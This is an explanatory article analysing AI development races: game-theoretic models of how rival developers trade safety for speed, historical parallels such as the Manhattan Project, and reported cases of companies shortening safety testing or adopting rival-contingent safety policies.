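# Racing to build advanced AI, and what a sudden breakthrough would change

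## What turns competition into a race

An AI race is a competition to build powerful artificial intelligence in which finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, and each competitor decides how fast to move based on what it believes about the others. The worry is that a developer that fears losing has a reason to spend less time on testing and precautions. Its rivals have the same reason, so they may all end up with more dangerous systems than any would have chosen alone. A sudden breakthrough by one competitor could increase or relieve this pressure, depending on how long the advantage lasts and how the others react. Many formal models of AI races descend from one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

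In late 2026 the strongest models come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to catch up, and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are some months behind. The White House titled its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and the plan opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). China's State Council had announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing date from that announcement, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

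### Three rivalries under one name

People use "AI arms race" for at least three things. One is military rivalry between states, where political scientists give the term a fairly strict meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more nations increase their military spending at abnormal rates, at the same time, because of their rivalry. Abnormal means above 10% a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5%. AI spending doesn't meet this definition. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, and in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1%. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew by some 31% a year, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, by Transformer's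 figures. But Wallace's definition concerns total military spending, and a small item can grow fast without changing the total much. Scharre prefers to speak of a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

When companies compete for customers, engineers and investors, the runner-up can still do very well. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI developers swap places on the leaderboards almost monthly, and that AI products show few of the network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join it) that let an early leader keep a market. On that description, the AI business looks like an ordinary competitive industry with unusually high costs.

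Most theorists of racing have in mind a contest for one decisive technology. This is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The case for such a program is based on the idea that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

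These rivalries overlap, since the same model can win customers, plan military logistics and help write its own successor. They still need separate names because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. For example, low military spending on AI does not show that nobody is racing to AGI.

### The conditions for a race

Competition becomes a race under four conditions. The reward for first place has to be much larger than the reward for second. Developers have to be able to advance faster by taking less care. The harm from carelessness has to fall on everyone, including careful developers. And competitors have to act on beliefs about one another, because none can see exactly how fast the others are going.

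The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, shows why a trade-off between safety and speed is not enough to create a race. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. Scharre uses the case as a warning about rushed AI. The programme's manager, though, blamed a funding deadline, which, unlike a rival's speed, can be changed by the people who set it.

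Shared harm matters because a developer can't escape it by standing aside. If a reckless developer could hurt only itself, its rivals could slow down and let it fail. When the damage reaches them anyway, their own caution protects them less. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, noted that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. These policies tie each company's level of care to what its rivals do.

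### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, shows how these conditions interact. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that skimps on reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the added danger.

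Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4. Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 6. A country that accelerates alone has three chances in four of getting 10 and one in four of getting 2, which averages 8, less the shared cost. Its slower rival averages 4, less the same cost. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are these, Country 1's first:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
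| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating, whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if Country 2 holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 accelerates. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other. Mutual acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

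Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else as it was:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If its rival is patient, each country now gets 6 by staying patient too and 5 by accelerating, so neither has a reason to accelerate first. If the rival accelerates, Country 1 still does better by accelerating, which yields 3, than by staying patient, which yields 1, because the rival has already imposed the shared cost on both. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries are patient and one where both rush. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In general, the switch to a stag hunt happens where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers.

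How to prevent a race to build AI depends on whether the competition is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on an agreement even if it is certain the other will keep it, so a promise is unlikely to hold unless somebody can punish cheating or change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so. The practical problem is then showing that neither side is secretly rushing, through inspections, shared information or some other means.

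Much of the public case for racing assumes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies this assumption and rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", because the technology would be so dangerous to whoever built it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which each country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so slowing down can only hurt the country that slows. But this result is nearly built into the model, because the payoff leaves out any disaster that both countries would share.

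A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a threshold for when competition turns into a race. Suppose both sides get zero if nobody builds superintelligence, a winner who keeps control of it gains W, and everybody loses D if control is lost. A side that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. If its rival holds off, a side therefore benefits from building only if p is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times worse, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times worse. Although much of the rhetoric is about losing the race, how bad that would be has no effect on the threshold. But the more a side dreads losing, the less it has to suspect its rival before it decides to build.

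These thresholds depend on the values put into them, and leaders may hold quite different ones. One reader of the post objected that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could put an enormous value on getting it quickly. Disagreement is also more damaging than the symmetrical tables suggest, because a single government or company that thinks the danger is small can push a worried one to accelerate. Suppose Country 1 believes the shared cost is 1 while Country 2 believes it is 3. Country 1 accelerates whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 expects this and accelerates too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1.

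If the danger is small, there may be no dilemma, because two careless players can do better than two careful ones. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole game and can reverse that ordering. Each player in a careful pair can expect to earn 59 in total, while each player in a careless pair can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual carelessness therefore leaves both players worse off than mutual care once the risk passes about 13%.

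Abraham and colleagues' model also relies heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to bring on the whole shared cost, a simplification they list among its limits. If a second accelerating country doubled that cost, then with c = 3, two accelerating countries would get nothing, while a country that held back against an accelerating rival would get 1. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The case for matching a reckless competitor therefore depends on believing that one's own recklessness adds little to the danger.

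Where that belief holds, suspicion alone can start a race. In the stag hunt table, Country 1 does better by accelerating if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Country 2 will accelerate. This calculation depends only on what Country 1 expects, so Country 1 may accelerate even if Country 2 is not doing so.

### A race against a mistaken belief

The Allied atomic bomb project of the Second World War is a hard case for any definition of a race, because one of the two sides was barely competing. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists who knew how good German science was feared what Germany might do with the discovery. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany was taking an interest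 in uranium. By the end of 1942 the United States was spending enormous sums on the Manhattan Project. That same year the German army concluded that nuclear research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The German groups that carried on never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The Allies did not know this, and they hurried. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started up the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago, because the building meant for it outside the city was not ready. The Allies still took some precautions. As *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, before testing a bomb, project scientists calculated whether one could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, and found the probability to be small.

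In November 1944 an American intelligence mission seized papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because his reason for joining no longer applied. Almost no one else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. The Germans had made the opposite mistake and underestimated the American project. When Werner Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, heard the news of Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe it.

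Germany's actual progress, then, had almost no effect on the Allied pace. Fear of a German bomb, which was reasonable on the evidence of 1939, was enough to drive the Allied project. But correcting the beliefs behind a race may not stop it, because by 1945 the project had its own momentum and a second purpose in the war against Japan.

The parallel with AI is plausible. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. China's published plans give the claim little support. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths towards general AI, and the government has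 made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Several heads of Chinese companies say they want AGI, but they have far less funding than their American counterparts. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, though they caution that this describes its public behaviour. They rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

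In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states misread each other. She argues that faster development could be safer if it happened in the open, but competitors who fear losing have good reason to hide their work.

### Whether the word fits AI

Some researchers would like to stop using the word "race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* (2019) that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would push everyone to field unsafe systems. Arbel and Tokson, who make the fullest case against the word, argue that a race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, whereas military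 and commercial AI will keep improving with no point at which anyone has won. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals, and that the word helps to create a race because each country reads the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

There is decent evidence that the word "race" affects policy. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, openly accepting a trade-off between safety and speed: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. But Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced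 chips to China, which is surprising if it believes it is in a sprint.

Those who defend the word "race" say the finish line is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If the first developer to get there can then improve its models faster than its rivals can, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the early stages of this feedback loop are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers.

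Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the one potential case for a lasting lead, but they doubt it would produce one. They expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity as the eventual limits, and they think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves. They may well be right, but competitors can race toward a finish line that isn't real if they believe in it, just as they could race against a German bomb that didn't exist. The contest for AGI is a race in this sense, at least among the American companies and officials who describe it in those terms. Whether the finish line is real does affect whether the winner keeps its lead. If rivals reach automated research a few months later and progress then slows for everyone, the developer that cut its testing to get there first will have taken the extra risk for a few months'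 lead.

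## How rivals come to trade safety for speed

A developer in a race can usually cut safety gradually, dropping one test, seeing what its rivals do, and then dropping another. To find out where this process ends, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a quantity that each team sets for itself and looks for the Nash equilibrium of the race.

### Safety as a quantity

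The model has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ (mu) equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8 and then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

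A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. An enmity of 0 means that a team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a disaster only has to destroy the technology's value for every team equally, so it could be an accident that provokes a complete ban rather than human extinction.

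Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, the gap in capability between two teams is usually larger than anything either could gain by skipping precautions. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the most reckless one wins, so the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

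### What the teams know about one another

The result depends on what the teams know when they choose. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals this loss, or es/µ = 1/n, which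 gives s = µ/(en). When µ is at least en, they choose complete safety (s = 1).

With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, and there is no chance of disaster. Any lower µ would bring s below 1. If µ were 1.5, for example, both teams would choose s = 0.75, and the chance of disaster would be 25%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, safety rises with capability. A weak team will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks, while a strong team will probably win and have to live with whatever risk it has taken. In the two-team example, suppose each team sets its safety level at a fraction k of its capability c, so that its score is (1 − k)c. Reducing safety by ε moves a team past any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)µ). For neither team to gain by changing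 its safety level, this increase multiplied by the value of winning, kc, must equal the expected loss from reducing safety, which is ε times the c/µ chance that the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when k is one half.

So a team with capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8. When two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the higher one averages 4/3, so the winner's safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33%.

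If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on enmity, e, and on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly its payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. A breakthrough that widened its lead would let it be more careful.

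In the example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while the follower takes no precautions. In three out of four races, the lead is less than 1 and the average chance of disaster is 5/9. The remaining races carry no risk, so the chance over all races is 5/12, or about 42%.

The general results are these:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster |
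|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] if µ is above e |

The most capable team wins whatever the teams know about their capabilities, just as it would if they all took full precautions, so their combined cuts to safety only add danger. In the example, a team that has not yet learned its capability can expect a payoff of 0.5 from a fully safe race. That falls to 0.33 if each team will know only its own capability, and to 0.29 if every capability will be public.

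### More teams, more enmity, more information

Changing the numbers one at a time shows what makes the race more dangerous, and where the usual pattern fails:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
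| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to risk disaster. Enmity here compares losing with disaster, so it also falls when people come to think that a disaster would be worse. The older model can already represent a disaster that is worse than winning is good, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a departure from it. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, then losing is 1 below winning and disaster is 10 below, so enmity is 0.1. The newer model does differ in that states either race or pause, with nothing in between, and luck helps to decide who wins.

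Adding a third team raises the danger in the original example, but the reason depends on what the teams know. When they know nothing about capabilities, each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. When capabilities are public, the top two teams tend to be closer together, as the average gap between them, µ/(n + 1), falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

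When capabilities are private information, however, adding rivals can reduce the danger. A team of a given capability takes more risk when it has more rivals, but the winner is also likely to be more capable because it is the best of a larger group. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, two teams are in danger only if both have capabilities below 1.5, which happens 9% of the time. Five teams are in danger only if all five are below 3, which happens about 8% of the time, and even then the winner is usually not far below 3 and takes little risk. Going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to just over 1%.

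Surprisingly, information raises the danger in this model. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add risk to a victory it would have had anyway. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a definite reason to take the risk. Having no information about capabilities is never more dangerous than having some.

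It is less clear whether teams should know one another's capabilities. With private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public information, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close in capability, which is more likely than every team being weak when µ is large. As µ grows, the chance of disaster shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ with private information but only 1/µ with public information. When µ and enmity are both low, public information can be safer. For example, with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, a team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety, which no team can have. If capabilities are public, a lead of 0.5 is enough, and one race in four has a lead that large. The chance of disaster is then 42% with public information and 56% with private information.

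These results don't justify keeping developers ignorant of the dangers of AI. In the model, every team already knows exactly how likely its system is to cause a disaster. A real developer might well become more careful if it discovered that its next system was more dangerous than it had thought. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach agreements.

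### How luck changes the effect of information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, make their practical advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. The result about information holds up only in part. In the original model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two states but add luck, which matters less as a number they call decisiveness, m, rises. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original.

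Luck matters most when the rivals are closely matched. In the original model, two states that know they are equal take no precautions, because the slightest extra caution would make a state lose. With luck added, if m is 4 and enmity is 1, they choose safety of 0.5, because cutting corners improves their odds only gradually. Luck makes less difference under private information, where much of the danger comes from weak states that know they are weak.

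Openness can therefore be the safer policy. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. At the same values, the original formulas put the chance of disaster at about 49% with either public or private information, so openness does almost no harm there even without luck. The case for preventing rivals from learning about each other depends on both high decisiveness and a large enough µ. The case for complete ignorance is more robust, because it remains at least as safe as private information when luck is included, though few developers know that little about themselves.

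More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves. The early history of the atomic bomb fits this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and spending rose steeply. But the war had also escalated by then, so it is hard to know how much of the change decisiveness caused.

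Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War races to show that both secrecy and openness can backfire. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. American officers privately believed they were far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union openly proved its abilities by launching the first satellite in October 1957, the Americans, who were close behind, sped up their own programme and reached orbit four months later. These cases are good evidence that beliefs about a rival affect effort, but weaker evidence about safety, since a failed satellite launch mainly harms the country that launches it.

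It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. By that reasoning, the AI race would be decisive if progress came from larger versions of known designs, but luck would matter more if progress required new ideas. They warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, but the warning still makes sense because states act on how decisive they believe the race is.

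### Whether fewer competitors would be safer

In the original model, a team's capability is fixed and somebody always builds the AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster once it arrives.

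They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." Dropping out would not protect a firm from a disaster caused by another, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about the technology while spending billions on it, though a less sincere person would behave the same way.

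Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes disaster less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra money on safety, but more likely when the number of firms exceeds it. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk of disaster in an industry with only a few serious competitors. Adding a publicly funded competitor that put safety before speed could encourage the private firms to be more careful, according to UChicago Harris.

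Other models of competition give less reason to fear it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a system now or test it for another period. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, which can push both to release too early. This danger grows when their systems are similar, because each firm then knows that if its own system is safe, its rival's probably is too. But similar systems also give each firm a reason to wait and see whether the other's release goes badly. When testing is imprecise, the firms can end up releasing less than would maximise their joint profits. This result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system after a period of harm, so it is much more relevant to faulty products than to a disaster nobody can undo.

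More competitors therefore probably make a race for one decisive technology more dangerous, as long as the newcomers are no more careful than the firms already in it. The exception under private information arises only when capability matters much more than risk-taking. It is also fragile, since the table's last two rows show that going from two teams to five slightly lowers the chance of disaster if capabilities are private, but more than doubles it if they are public.

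### The remaining assumptions

The original model is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a team that is about to lose may already be running dangerous tests. A beaten team may also carry on and build its own system, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues say their own model leaves out. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the chance of disaster depend on a weighted average of both sides' safety. Each side then receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. For example, with no information, two teams, enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the original model gives complete safety and no chance of disaster. If the loser's precautions count for as much as the winner's, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

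It also gives every team the same enmity. But if capabilities are public, only the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose safety of 0.8 against a follower with enmity of 0.5, but only 0.4 against one with enmity of 1. Rivals may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to mind more than autocracies, and find that a democracy would take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Their premise about regimes is debatable, but the same reasoning applies to any two rivals who mind a disaster to different degrees.

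Treating safety as a single choice is a more serious simplification. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reducing their precautions little by little until they reach the equilibrium, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. In a real race, a team can respond to what its rival has just done, as players did in the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A careful team can then threaten to speed up if its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that such responses can keep two firms restrained, although hidden capabilities make this harder.

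Timing can also change which gaps are dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that choose when to deploy a risky technology and can wait until they have learned to make it safer. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In the original model, a wider gap never increases the risk if capabilities are public.

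Some safety work slows a commercial AI developer down, but some also helps it compete. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, because such spending is hard to separate from improving the product. But customers can't easily see precautions against rare catastrophes, and most of the harm those precautions prevent would fall on other people. A company under pressure could therefore make its products more reliable every year while spending less time checking whether its next model is dangerous.

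## Whether competition has made AI developers less careful

The theory predicts that a developer with rivals will take fewer precautions than it would without them. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have competed for as long as they have sold chatbots, and there is no record of what any of them would have done alone. A company that doubles its safety work may still be less careful than it would have been without rivals, if its models have become three times as dangerous. If a company shortens its tests, the reason may be a quicker method or a staff shortage rather than competition. Researchers can control for such factors in laboratory experiments that simulate a race, but the participants in those experiments are not companies.

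The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of what companies did just after a rival moved, the reasons they gave, and what their employees said. It is also lopsided, because companies announce their delays, while news of shortened tests usually comes from leaks.

### Hurried launches

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a company changing its habits because of a rival. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 it reported that the company was speeding up its product reviews and would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and its head, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". An advertisement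 for Bard included a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That April, Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled staff who judged that Bard was not ready. Google said responsible AI was still a priority.

The timing and the participants' statements suggest that competition led Google to relax its reviews. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot even if it made mistakes. Without rivals, Google might still have relaxed its reviews after learning this, though probably not within ten weeks. The case also concerns false or offensive answers, so it is weak evidence about how competition affects precautions against a catastrophe.

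The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o, which launched that May, into about a week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI had Google in mind when it set the date. But OpenAI's leaders chose that date themselves and could have moved it.

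In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had once taken months, and people familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, offers another explanation, which is that the company was releasing improved models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower expert-led studies. Automation could make a short test as good as a long one, but OpenAI needed faster tests because it was releasing models faster, and competition may well have driven the faster releases.

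### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for dangerous models. A model rated "High" for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. The 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI change these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

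Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but part of the reasoning behind it is sound. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, guarding a similar model prevents few attacks. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developer's control adds a new danger. And if every developer adopted the same clause, each could stay slightly more careful than its least careful rival while all of them became far less careful than they are now.

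OpenAI's recent decisions have mostly tightened its requirements, so it has not needed the clause to explain them. In August 2026, it said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. It was still using the framework in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company rated its Astra model Critical for hacking ability that month, the first model to get that rating.

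Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time, though Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the promise if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry-wide steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

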